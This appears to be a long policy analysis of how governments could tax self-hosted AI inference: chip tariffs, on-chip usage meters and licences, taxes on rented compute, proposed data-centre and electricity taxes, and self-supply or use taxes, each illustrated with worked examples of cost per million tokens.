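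The proclamation defines a data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An API provider's largest sites qualify for the exemption, but a server room at an insurance company doesn't. The insurer might still be exempt as a startup, which here means an emerging growth company, a category in securities law that can include firms with revenues of more than $1 billion a year. But a large, long-established insurer that imported H200s for its own claims department would seem to owe the tariff. On a $30,000 chip it would come to $7,500, or 18 cents per million tokens at 80% use if the chip matched the output in the earlier example. The insurer could avoid the tariff by buying B200s instead. The tariff thus charges some self-hosters and exempts the biggest API providers, the reverse of what most deployment taxes do.

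The exemption for data centres may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department owed the president a review of that market by 1 July, and that it had still not appeared in late August. On 23 October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported in August that the administration was preparing a broader tariff that could extend to servers, laptops and game consoles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that companies committing to manufacture in the United States would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. That exemption makes sense as industrial policy, but a chip's origin is unrelated to how much AI its owner runs.

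The November proposal for a separate set of tariffs, aimed at countries with excess manufacturing capacity, excludes semiconductors and IT equipment, as 안 (2026) explains in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*. According to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*, Taiwan would face a tariff of up to 15%, with exemptions for chips, computers and servers, and the American government plans a hearing in January 2027.

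CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on all chips and servers for data centres would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centres and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA represents companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate is probably high. Still, any hardware levy discourages investment before anyone has run a model, harmful or not.

### Chips that count their own work

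A levy at sale is based on how much a machine could do. Taxing its actual use would require a meter, which would be hardest for the owner to tamper with if it were inside the chip.

A usage counter would work like a car's odometer. The chip would add up the operations it performed and store the total where the owner's software couldn't reset it. Once a year, the owner would send a reading to the tax authority with the payment. The chip would sign the reading with a secret key that the manufacturer had built in, which would prove that the number came from that chip. Today's accelerators have activity counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. But the owner's software reads and resets them, so an owner could report any number.

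Attestation identifies the software as well as the chip. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of what it loads and signs a report of it. Nvidia has offered a version of this since the H100, mainly so that customers who rent a chip can check that it is running genuine firmware with its security features switched on. For attestation to support a token tax, the owner would have to run an approved program that counts tokens, and the signed report would show that they had. Nvidia's reports cover firmware and settings but don't record which model ran or how many tokens it processed.

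The state could also collect the tax in advance, by requiring a licence that runs out after a set amount of work. The owner would pay for, say, 1,000 quintillion operations and receive a signed code that worked on only one chip. The chip would check the code, add the operations to its allowance and count down as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner bought another licence. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection. Prepaid electricity meters in South Africa work in much the same way, with 20-digit codes that customers buy in shops.

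The researcher James Petrie has proposed adding such licences to AI chips through their firmware to enforce export controls. Some existing products already use similar licensing. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several users slows down if it can't find a valid licence, and Intel has sold server processors with extra features that owners pay to activate. No accelerator on sale comes with a computing allowance that its owner must renew.

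For any of these designs, the state would also need to know who owns each chip. As an answer to self-hosting, Irwin and colleagues call for research on whether attestation can verify how a company has used its GPUs, whether an international registry of advanced GPUs is feasible, and whether mechanisms on the chip could do the tracking. The registry idea comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), who proposed it as a way to follow who can train and run frontier models. Irwin and colleagues add that regulators would need some way to establish which companies use AI labour at all, and they leave all of these as open problems.

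A registry without meters would show only a company's capacity. The state could charge an annual fee per chip. Like a levy at sale, this would charge light users as much per chip as heavy users, but it could also cover chips people bought before the law existed.

### Taxing operations instead of tokens

A chip can count operations by itself, but only software can count tokens. Metering in hardware therefore leads naturally to a tax on operations. For inference, a rough rule is

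operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens

or a third of the figure for training on the same number of tokens. At the invented rate of $1 per quintillion operations, the tax would be:

| Model | Operations per million tokens | Tax per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.008 quintillion | $0.008 |
| Ergo, 55 billion in use | 0.11 quintillion | $0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 quintillion | $0.14 |

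Unlike a levy at sale, this tax gives owners a reason to generate fewer tokens. It also charges light and heavy users the same amount per token. But it tracks capability poorly. Ergo is a far better model than Llama 3.3, which Meta released two years earlier, yet Ergo's users would pay less tax.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens for a related reason. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the operations. The model still replaces as much human work, but a tax on operations would fall by half while a tax on tokens would stay the same. They also argue that a token tax would let the state set different rates for different models. In their comparison of taxes on automation, both taxes score high on how easily the state could audit them, but the risk to innovation is rated high for the operations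 tax and low for the token tax.

The high audit score for tokens looks too generous. Irwin and colleagues concede elsewhere that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, and that checking token counts would currently require companies to open their models to inspectors, because less intrusive methods don't yet work. Checking is even harder with self-hosters, who control the software that counts the tokens. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, and self-hosting may be the best reason to do so. API providers would pay by the token, and owners of large private clusters would pay by the operation.

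A tax on operations would need its own rules to prevent avoidance. The American performance score gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. If the tax did the same, compressing a model from 16 bits to 4 could cut the bill by three-quarters with a fairly small loss of quality. If the tax ignored the number of bits, compression would not lower the tax per operation, but a scientist who needed precise numbers would pay no more per operation than someone running a chatbot at low precision. The counter would also record operations used for scientific simulations and much of the work in film studios, so the state would still need to offer refunds.

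### Privacy and security

A signed annual total would reveal little more about a company than its electricity bill does. Reports that identify the software are more intrusive because they could show which model a hospital or law firm uses and when. These organisations would also have to trust that the approved program counted tokens without copying them. Engineers can limit this risk by having the chip send only the final count, but an owner cannot easily verify what closed hardware does.

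The meter would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's attestation from servers they could physically access. The attack could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Companies designed these systems mainly to protect customers' data from remote attackers and prying cloud staff, and a tax meter would face a more determined opponent. Large companies might still comply because tampering would leave physical evidence and expose them to prosecution, but those risks would deter a criminal group less.

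Licences are also dangerous because whoever can refuse to renew one can switch off the chip. A thief who stole the signing key could issue free licences to everyone. If the system also let the authority cancel licences remotely, the thief could shut down hospitals and banks. Foreign buyers would have to trust the government that held the key. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that a kill switch would help hackers and hostile states. Under an American licensing law, Nvidia could no longer make that denial, and buyers abroad would have a strong reason to choose Chinese chips, which would have no American meter.

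Phones and laptops would be the machines least worth metering. A person who runs a model with 4 billion parameters and processes 10,000 tokens a day performs about 0.03 quintillion operations a year. At $1 per quintillion operations, the tax would be about three cents a year.

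## Charging through compute providers and data centres

A company that runs an open-weight model on rented accelerators gets a monthly bill for machine time. A state could add a tax to that bill, and a few American states and cities already tax rented computing in general. However, the compute provider knows how many hours each customer used but normally not what ran on the machines. Companies that own their servers get no such bill. Recent proposals in Congress would reach some of them through charges on a data centre's receipts or electricity use.

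### Taxing every accelerator hour

The simplest tax would apply to all rented accelerators, whatever customers do with them. For the $24-an-hour server in the break-even example, a 10% tax comes to $2.40 an hour. The tax per token depends on how busy the customer keeps the server:

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per hour | Tax per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 million | $0.25 |
| 20% | 2.4 million | $1.00 |
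| 3% | 0.36 million | $6.67 |

Light users pay the most tax per token, as they do under a hardware levy. But someone who rents a half-idle server can stop paying by giving it up, while the owner of a chip has already paid the levy.

An hourly tax would also remove much of the advantage that a deployment tax gives to self-hosting. In the example, a 10% tax on API sales alone lowers the monthly use at which self-hosting breaks even from 40 billion tokens to 25 billion. If rented hours are also taxed at 10%, the break-even level rises back to 36 billion. It stays below 40 billion because the self-hoster's staff costs are untaxed.

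API providers also rent accelerators, so the state would tax them twice, on their machine time and on the tokens they sell, unless it let them subtract the first tax from the second, as with a hardware levy. A provider that sold the server's 9.6 million tokens at $3 per million would owe $2.88 in deployment tax for the hour. It would subtract the $2.40 already paid on the rent and pay the remaining 48 cents.

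As with a hardware levy, film studios and scientists would pay too, and so would developers training new models. Faivre and Cen consider taxing training an advantage, because a token tax misses it. They also think a percentage suits rented computing better than a fixed sum per hour, since an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one. But a provider could avoid a percentage tax by charging very little for accelerators and a lot for storage, so the law would need a rule for splitting a combined price.

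### Letting customers declare what they run

American sales taxes deal with a similar problem through exemption certificates. A shop that buys chairs to resell gives the wholesaler a signed certificate and pays no tax on the chairs. The wholesaler keeps the certificate, and if the wholesaler accepted it in good faith, the state pursues the shop for any false claim.

The law could presume that every hour of accelerator use is taxable inference unless the customer certifies otherwise. A film studio would certify that it uses the accelerators for rendering, and an API provider would certify that it already pays tax on its sales. If customers instead paid tax only on the hours they reported as inference, the tax would raise little from those who chose not to report.

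Many customers do more than one kind of work on the same machines. A drug company that rents a server for 1,000 hours might certify that it used 70% of them for simulations, and pay $720 in tax instead of $2,400. The provider can't check that percentage and doesn't need to, because the customer is responsible for it. Maryland uses a similar certificate for its 3% tax on data and information technology services, which began in July 2025. A business that will use a service in several states can give the seller the certificate and pay Maryland directly for the share it uses there.

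Certificates would work reasonably well for large companies, whose auditors would object to a false statement on a tax form. They would do little to deter a customer who already intends to break the law. The tax authority would also need a way to choose which certificates to investigate, and the provider's records are the obvious source.

### Recognising the workload

Large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing customers use and whether it is for inference or training, according to Irwin and colleagues, who cite earlier research on overseeing AI through the cloud. Collecting this data is easiest when the customer buys a managed service. Hugging Face, for example, rents out dedicated machines by the hour and loads the customer's chosen model onto them, so it knows which model is running. When a customer rents a bare machine, the provider has to infer what is running from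 power use, chip activity and network traffic.

Providers can generally tell a large training run from a chat service if the customer isn't trying to hide anything. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world. A chat service is busier at noon than at midnight and sends small amounts of text to many people.

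Small jobs are much harder to classify. A single server that summarises insurance claims overnight has a steady load and little traffic, much like one running a simulation or retraining a small model. A customer who wanted to avoid the tax could also run other work alongside the model to make its usage pattern harder to recognise.

Even a fairly accurate classifier would make many mistakes if self-hosted inference were a small part of all rented computing. Suppose it accounts for 10,000 of a provider's 100,000 accelerator hours. A classifier that recognises 95% of those hours and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9,500 hours correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so about a third of the taxed hours would be errors. A tax authority could use the classifier to choose whom to audit, but it would be too inaccurate to determine what someone owes.

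To do better, the provider would have to inspect what its customers run. Many companies rent private hardware so that nobody else sees their data. Some also use confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts its memory so that even the provider's staff can't read it. If the tax required inspections, a hospital would have to expose patient records or buy its own servers, which would take it outside the tax.

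Irwin and colleagues suggest counting tokens inside the protected part of the chip, but leave open how to do this confidentially, at scale and without slowing the model much.

### Token audits and norm rates

In all three stages of Irwin and colleagues' plan for checking token counts, the compute provider is the intermediary between the government and the AI company whose model it hosts.

In the first stage, the provider counts tokens without access to the model's internals, and the tax authority compares this count with the company's own. A dishonest company can report too few tokens by choosing among valid ways to split the same text, substituting a cheaper model for an expensive one, or leaving out the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. Irwin and colleagues hope researchers can develop watermarks that verify the number of tokens and the type of model, and ways to estimate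 hidden reasoning from questions and answers.

A simpler way to check an API provider would be to compare its customers' invoices with its tax return. The adversary in Irwin and colleagues' example overcharges its customers and under-reports to the state, so the invoices would add up to more tokens than the return. This check wouldn't work for a self-hoster, which sends no invoices.

If the count fails, the second stage applies a norm rate. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on official norm prices because a company that sells oil to its own subsidiary can report almost any price. For AI, an independent commission would publish the average number of tokens per request for each type of model. A company whose reported use was suspiciously low would pay tax based on the average instead.

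Suppose the norm for a model is 4,000 tokens per request, and a company reports a million requests but only a billion tokens. At 30 cents per million tokens, it would owe $1,200 based on the norm, instead of $300 based on its reported tokens. But the authority needs to know which model the company used and how many requests it handled. A host might be able to count an AI company's requests as they arrive over the network, but it would struggle to count requests on a customer's private server, where one program can send them to another without using the network.

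The third stage is a white-box audit, in which the company shows outside auditors how its model produced the tokens. It is the only stage available today, but AI companies would object that it exposes their intellectual property. That objection is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can already inspect. A self-hoster's sensitive material is its record of requests, which may contain medical or legal files. The self-hoster can also edit that record before the audit.

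All three stages work best when the host is independent of the taxpayer and can observe its traffic:

| Arrangement | Who would do the checking | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI company sells access to a model on rented machines | Independent compute provider | Tokens, if the methods improve |
| Cloud company sells access to its own model | The same company | Its own count |
| Customer runs a private model on rented accelerators | Independent compute provider | Hours, power and volume of traffic |
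| Company runs a model on its own cluster | Nobody | Nothing |

Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a cloud company that hosts its own model, so the company would in effect audit itself. They acknowledge that self-hosted models have no natural intermediary.

For rented accelerators, a norm based on hours would be more practical than one based on requests. The authority could assume, for instance, that the $24-an-hour server processes 6 million tokens an hour, half its capacity. At 30 cents per million, the customer would owe $1.80 an hour, or 7.5% of the rent. A company that processed 9.6 million tokens an hour would effectively pay 19 cents per million, and one that processed 2.4 million would pay 75 cents.

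The law could let customers pay for their actual use if they can prove it. But only customers below the norm would then produce records, and the state would collect less than if everyone paid the norm. Setting the norm at full capacity would solve this. At 12 million tokens an hour, the charge would be $3.60, or 15% of the rent, and nearly every customer would have a reason to keep a count that an auditor could check. The count would still come from software the customer controls, unless the chip kept a tamper-resistant record.

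### Existing taxes and identity checks

Chicago has taxed rented computing for years, regardless of what customers run on it. Its tax on leases of personal property first covered ordinary equipment and now also applies when a customer uses a provider's computer remotely. The rate was 11% in 2025, and the city has since raised it. At 11%, the tax on the $24-an-hour server would be $2.64 an hour, or about 28 cents per million tokens at 80% use. A 10% deployment tax would add a similar amount, 30 cents, to an API price of $3 per million tokens.

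Chicago taxes the share of a service that customers use in the city. That share is easy to estimate for a program that employees open at their desks, but harder for a model that sorts documents overnight in an Iowa data centre with no user present. The tax also applies to much ordinary software delivered over the internet, so it raises the cost of computing in general without singling out AI.

Any tax on rented accelerators requires the provider to know who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American compute providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 it had not issued a final rule. The proposal was a security measure, so a tax authority would have learned very little from it about an American insurer running a downloaded model.

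A less ambitious rule might be enough for tax purposes. Payment platforms already send American tax authorities an annual statement of what many online sellers received. Congress could similarly require compute providers to report each business customer's tax number and accelerator hours. The authorities would then know, for example, that an insurer had rented 8,000 hours, and could ask what it used them for. Providers already hold billing details for nearly all their customers, so the extra cost would probably be modest.

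Customers can also rent computing power abroad. Data takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the eastern United States to Europe and back, which hardly matters when a summary takes several seconds to write. An American customer can avoid a tax on US data centres by choosing one in Norway, but if the tax is on the customer's purchase, the Norwegian provider owes the same amount as an American one.

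European countries already collect value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, American states have been able to require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax. A large foreign provider would probably comply with a similar requirement to keep its American business. A small one that takes payment in cryptocurrency might not, and the customers keenest to avoid attention would be the most likely to use it.

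### Owned clusters and the Wyden proposal

A tax on rented computing gives large users a reason to buy their own computers instead. Faivre and Cen see this as the tax's main weakness, because a firm that builds or operates its own data centre makes no taxable purchase of computing. The state could tax internal use as well, but they point out that such a tax would make sense only as a charge per unit of computing, since an internal transfer has no price.

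They have the same worry about a tax on API use, which could encourage companies to develop their own AI. But they argue that a low tax probably wouldn't lead companies outside the AI industry to develop it from scratch, because that is expensive. Open-weight models make this argument less reassuring, since a company can download one instead of developing its own. They also suggest combining a tax on API use with one on data centres, which deals with self-hosting more directly.

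Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, has proposed a data centre tax that assigns a price to internal use. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's August 2026 white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, describes a tax on the gross receipts of American data centres at a "low single-digit rate". The company that operates the data centre and can sell its services would pay the tax. In October, Wyden followed the white paper with draft legislation that would also end several tax breaks for data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

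The staff recognised that a company using its own data centre for its own AI service has no separate receipts to tax. For the largest companies, they would therefore calculate a minimum from costs:

deemed receipts = (share of asset costs + annual expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

The company would pay tax on its actual receipts or the deemed amount, whichever was higher. Suppose a data centre's buildings and equipment cost $4 billion, and the law counts a quarter of that each year. If rent, wages and electricity add $500 million and the markup is 10%, deemed receipts are $1.65 billion. At a tax rate of 3%, the company would owe $49.5 million, even if it sold only $400 million of computing to outsiders and used the rest itself.

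The white paper gives two examples of who might face this minimum. One is an operator with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. The other is a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services, and the minimum would then apply to any data centre that provides more than half its services to that customer. The staff would also apply the minimum where a large company controls a data centre through guarantees or other financing without owning it.

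These rules would reach a good deal of AI use that a tax on sales of access misses, such as research by a company as large as Google using its own unreleased models. Most self-hosters are far too small to be covered, and the white paper also exempts two groups entirely. Corporate IT departments are exempt if they are small, serve only the company's own workforce and belong to a company that sells no AI or cloud services. Small local data centre operators are exempt if they don't sell to a hyperscaler (one of the few companies that run the largest clouds).

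| Who runs the model | Would the tax apply? |
|---|---|
| Hyperscaler using its own data centre | Yes, through the deemed minimum |
| Company renting from a hyperscaler | Yes, on the rent |
| Company renting from a small local operator | No |
| Company with its own servers in someone else's data centre | Only on the charge for space and power |
| Insurer with a small server room for its staff | No |
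| Bank with a $3 billion cluster for its own use | Apparently not |
| Person with a laptop | No |

The bank would owe nothing even if its cluster is too large for the IT exemption, because it has no receipts to tax and only about an eighth of the $25 billion in assets that would trigger the deemed minimum. The exemption therefore makes no difference to self-hosters that have no receipts and fall below that threshold. To include the bank, Congress would have to lower the threshold to about $3 billion.

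The tax would be small for companies that rent servers. A 3% tax on the server that rents for $24 an hour is 72 cents an hour, or 7.5 cents per million tokens at 80% use. A company that owned the same server and paid another firm $1,800 a month to house it would bear only $54 a month in tax, or less than one cent per million tokens.

The outcome would also depend on what counts as a "small" local operator and as the "internet infrastructure" that the white paper exempts. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson note in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis, that the white paper defines neither term. They also worry that the rule on complex financing could cover companies that only lend to data centres.

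Faivre and Cen suggest another way to identify data centres doing taxable AI work, based on how firms describe themselves. If a company markets AI products, the state could tax all its data centre activity, so officials wouldn't have to define AI. But an insurer that uses a downloaded model to process claims doesn't market itself as an AI company, so the tax would again leave out most self-hosters.

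### Depreciation and the Warner bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would instead take a tax break away from AI data centres. American businesses can currently deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it, a rule known as 100% bonus depreciation. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would disallow this for property used in an AI data centre, so the owner would spread the deduction over several years.

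The owner still deducts the same total and loses only by waiting for it. On a $30,000 accelerator, with a 21% corporate tax rate, the standard five-year schedule and 5% interest, the delay costs about $500. The accelerator in the earlier levy example processes 42 billion tokens at 80% use, so the delay costs roughly one cent per million tokens. The owner bears the same total cost whether the chip runs constantly or stands idle.

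The bill's definition has no minimum size. It covers a structure dedicated to computing and network equipment, including at least one GPU, if at least 20% of it is used for developing or operating AI. A self-hoster with a separate server building could qualify, while one with a server room inside its head office probably wouldn't. Buildings with a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a standard for environmental design, are exempt however much AI they run.

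The 20% test brings back the problem of classifying workloads. Lautz and colleagues note that the bill doesn't specify how to measure the share. An owner might measure it by floor area, electricity or machine hours and get three different answers. In their revenue estimates, they assumed that between 35% and 70% of data centres would exceed the threshold. Combined with different assumptions about LEED ratings, this produced estimates of $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion over ten years.

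### Charging by the kilowatt-hour

When nobody sells computing, the state can still measure the electricity it uses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced in August 2026, would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. It would apply to facilities that primarily contain computing equipment and have a rated capacity or peak load above one megawatt. The bill doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, so a data centre that streams films would pay the same rate. Power generated on-site also counts, according to Salinas's announcement on Capitol Releases, so owners couldn't avoid the tax by using their own generators.

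The tax on a server that draws 10 kilowatts would be 10 cents an hour. If the server processes 9.6 million tokens in that hour, the tax is about one cent per million tokens. For an API that charges $3 per million tokens, that is a third of 1% of the price, too little to affect the choice between an API and self-hosting.

Most self-hosters wouldn't pay even that. About 100 such servers fit under one megawatt, or perhaps 75 to 80 once cooling is counted. A hundred servers at 80% use process about 0.7 trillion tokens a month, roughly half of what AT&T uses. AT&T could therefore run its workload from three sites of about 65 servers each without paying, unless the law treated them as one facility. A company above the threshold could also argue that its server rooms are part of an office building, which doesn't "primarily" contain computers.

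State proposals set different thresholds. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' bill analysis, *SB 1168* (2026), describes an electricity surcharge that starts at 20 megawatts. Warner's bill would make data centres of 25 megawatts or more report their electricity and water use.

| Rule | Where it starts | 10-kilowatt servers that fit below it | Tokens they could process in a month |
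|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas electricity tax | 1 megawatt | 100 | 0.7 trillion |
| California surcharge | 20 megawatts | 2,000 | 14 trillion |
| Warner reporting duty | 25 megawatts | 2,500 | 18 trillion |

Leddy reports that Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a charge on 176 billion kilowatt-hours. That matches a widely used estimate of what all American data centres consumed in 2023, so a larger industry would probably pay more.

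Virginia adopted an electricity surtax on data centres in 2026. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Operators that generate their own power must report their use every quarter, and state officials verify it. Virginia also kept its tax breaks for building data centres. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes this as exempting business inputs while taxing a reasonable proxy for the costs that data centres impose on others.

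Electricity use is a good proxy for strain on the grid, which is the same whether a server runs a chatbot or a payroll system. But it doesn't track AI use well, because a server uses less electricity per query when it processes queries in batches. Based on the figures given earlier, a self-hoster who answered 64 queries one at a time would pay 11 to 20 times as much tax as one who ran them together.

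Electricity use also does not reflect how dangerous the work is. At the example server's speed, writing 1,000 fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each takes about 0.3 kilowatt-hours and would incur a third of a cent in tax. A model with its safeguards removed uses about as much power per token as the original.

### Lost investment and computing that moves abroad

Opponents argue that taxing computing would discourage a valuable technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that higher costs would slow the spread of AI, especially among small firms, and therefore productivity growth. It also expects investment to move abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where AI companies already want to build.

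ITIF also disputes the fiscal case. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, compared with an average fall of about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. This is a fair reply to claims that revenue is about to collapse, but it doesn't address taxes meant to pay for grid upgrades or discourage harmful uses, which would be worth considering even if revenue kept growing.

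The Tax Foundation's main objection to Wyden's plan is that a tax on receipts ignores costs. Lautz and colleagues show that a 4% tax on receipts can amount to 40% of net income for a company that keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, or 200% for one that keeps $2. Amazon's cloud business has recently kept about a third of its revenue, and a company with that margin would pay nearer 12% of its net income. The objection is stronger for smaller operators with thin margins, though they could pass some of the tax on to customers.

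Supporters reply that demand for data centres is strong enough to absorb a small tax. The Senate staff put hyperscalers' 2026 spending on data centres at roughly $700 billion. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Salinas's tax would raise about 2% as much, and not all of it from those five companies. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that blocking data centres would send them overseas, but predicts that companies will build them without all the present subsidies.

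The Tax Foundation's own figures also suggest that Warner's bill would do limited damage. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. It would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth. The lost revenue is a substantial share of what the bill would raise, but it is small relative to the economy.

These replies hold only for low tax rates. The $5.56 corrective tax in the earlier example of catastrophic risk would add about $53 an hour to the cost of the $24 server at 80% use. At that rate, almost any customer that could move its computing abroad would do so unless the tax still applied there.

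Whether relocation matters depends on the purpose of the tax. When a data centre moves from Virginia to Brazil, Virginia loses the revenue, but the data centre also stops straining the state's grid and water supply. But a fraudster who switches from an American server to a Brazilian one can still target the same victims. A corrective tax on harmful use therefore has to depend on where the customer is, or where the harm occurs, rather than where the machines are.

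Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens in the customer's country, but their plan relies on a bill for tokens, which a self-hoster doesn't receive. They accept that taxes affect where innovative firms locate, and suggest phasing the tax in as AI profits grow.

Wyden's white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres, but it has a rule for data centres in space. If a company claimed that its orbiting servers were outside the United States, American customers would have to withhold tax from what they paid it. Congress could apply the same rule to servers on the ground abroad. At a 3% rate, a company that rented the $24-an-hour server in Norway would withhold 72 cents an hour and send it to the Treasury. That would work for companies that keep proper accounts and expect audits. If a private person paid a foreign provider by card or in cryptocurrency, the government would have to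 rely on that person to declare the rental.

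## Charging whoever runs the model

The last option is to tax the person or company that runs the model. This tax could cover every kind of self-hosting, including a laptop at home and a server rented abroad, because it doesn't depend on who sold the machine or where it is. But users would have to report their own use, and often nobody else has a record of it. Governments already have taxes that rely on self-reporting.

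### Taxes on what people supply to themselves

In the United States, buyers owe use tax when a seller doesn't collect sales tax. If someone in Minnesota orders a $1,000 computer from a shop that doesn't collect the state's 6.875% sales tax, the buyer owes the state $68.75. Manzi (2015), in *Use Tax Collection on Income Tax Returns in Other States*, explains that every state with a general sales tax also has a use tax, and that buyers subtract any sales tax they paid elsewhere. Use tax is meant to protect the tax base and put local shops on an equal footing with sellers who don't collect sales tax. A use tax on AI would likewise put API providers on an equal footing with self-hosting.

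The existing use tax wouldn't charge whoever runs the model, because it is a percentage of the purchase price and the weights are free. A legislature would have to make running the model the taxable event.

European value-added tax comes closer. Insurers and banks mostly can't reclaim VAT as other businesses do, because their own services are exempt. An insurer that buys €100,000 of services at a 20% rate bears €20,000 in VAT, while one that has its own staff do the work pays no VAT on their wages. To prevent distortion of competition, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006), the EU's main VAT law, lets member states treat a service that a business supplies to itself as a sale if the business couldn't have fully reclaimed the VAT on buying it. Member states can apply this rule narrowly. In Ireland, according to Better Regulation's *Self-supply of services*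 (2011), self-supply counts as a sale only where regulations provide for it.

A car maker can reclaim the VAT on tokens, so it has no VAT reason to self-host, and the self-supply rule does not cover it. A deployment tax that no business could reclaim would give every company, like the insurer, a tax reason to self-host, so a self-supply rule would have to cover them all.

### How an insurer would pay

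Suppose a government taxes tokens at 2% of their value and applies the tax to self-hosters too. An insurer runs an open-weight model on the $24-an-hour server from the break-even example and processes 7 billion tokens a month.

The insurer would register because it decides what the model does and uses the output. The compute provider and the publisher of the weights wouldn't need to. If a parent company ran the model for ten subsidiaries, it should register for the whole group, so that it couldn't split its use into ten amounts too small to tax.

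Next, the insurer would count its tokens. The program that runs the model can log them, but the law would have to specify whether the count includes hidden reasoning, tests, failed requests and text stored from an earlier request. API price lists already cover most of these cases, so the law could copy their rules.

The insurer then has to value tokens that it never sold. European law has two methods. For services that a business gives away or puts to private use, the Council of the European Union chose the full cost of providing them. For services that a business supplies to itself for business purposes, the Council of the European Union chose the open market value. With the API price of $3 per million tokens and the costs in the break-even example, the methods give:

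| | One server, 7 billion tokens a month | Ten servers, 70 billion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $21,000 | $210,000 |
| **2% tax on market value** | **$420** | **$4,200** |
| Full cost | $37,450 | $195,000 |
| **2% tax on full cost** | **$749** | **$3,900** |

A tax on cost would charge the smaller company nearly twice as much per token, because its staff costs are spread over fewer tokens. A tax on market value would charge both companies the same amount per token. Market value is unusually easy to find for open-weight models, since API providers publish prices for the same models. It is harder to find for a model that the insurer has trained further on its own claims, because nobody else sells that model, but the price of the original model would be a reasonable substitute.

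The insurer could subtract tax it had already paid on the same use, as buyers do under American use tax. A 10% tax on the server's rent would come to about $1,750 a month, enough that the insurer would owe nothing more.

An auditor would start with records that other companies hold. The rental invoices show 730 hours of use, enough for the server to process at most 8.8 billion tokens, so a tax return reporting 7 billion is plausible. A return reporting 1 billion might also be accurate, since some companies leave their machines mostly idle. If the insurer owned its chips, the auditor could work out a similar maximum from the purchase records, and the electricity bill would give some idea of whether the machines had been heavily used.

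Only the server logs show the actual number of tokens, and the insurer can edit those logs. Making false logs agree with the rest of its business would be harder. If it settled 100,000 claims in the month, and a sample showed that the model used 70,000 tokens per claim, the logs should show a total of about 7 billion.

If the logs were missing, the authority could apply a norm rate. Washington State did something similar when it upheld a tax bill based on industry averages for a landscaping business that had supplied too little information (Nunes, 2022, *Wash. Auditor Properly Used Industry Average To Assess Tax*).

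### The workforce condition in H.R. 10044

H.R. 10044 appears to be the only bill in Congress that deals with this case directly. Its rule for open-weight models applies only when a company deploys one "to reduce workforce costs", in the words of Rep. Greg Casar's office. This condition spares hobbyists and most researchers, but it also makes the tax depend on why a company's wage bill changed, which is hard to prove.

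Suppose the insurer employs 200 clerks at $60,000 each. The table shows three ways its next year might go:

| | Clerks | Claims | Total pay | Pay per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it runs the model | 200 | 100,000 | $12.0 million | $120 |
| The model replaces 40 clerks | 160 | 100,000 | $9.6 million | $96 |
| The model handles growth | 200 | 130,000 | $12.0 million | $92 |
| The insurer loses customers and barely uses the model | 160 | 80,000 | $9.6 million | $120 |

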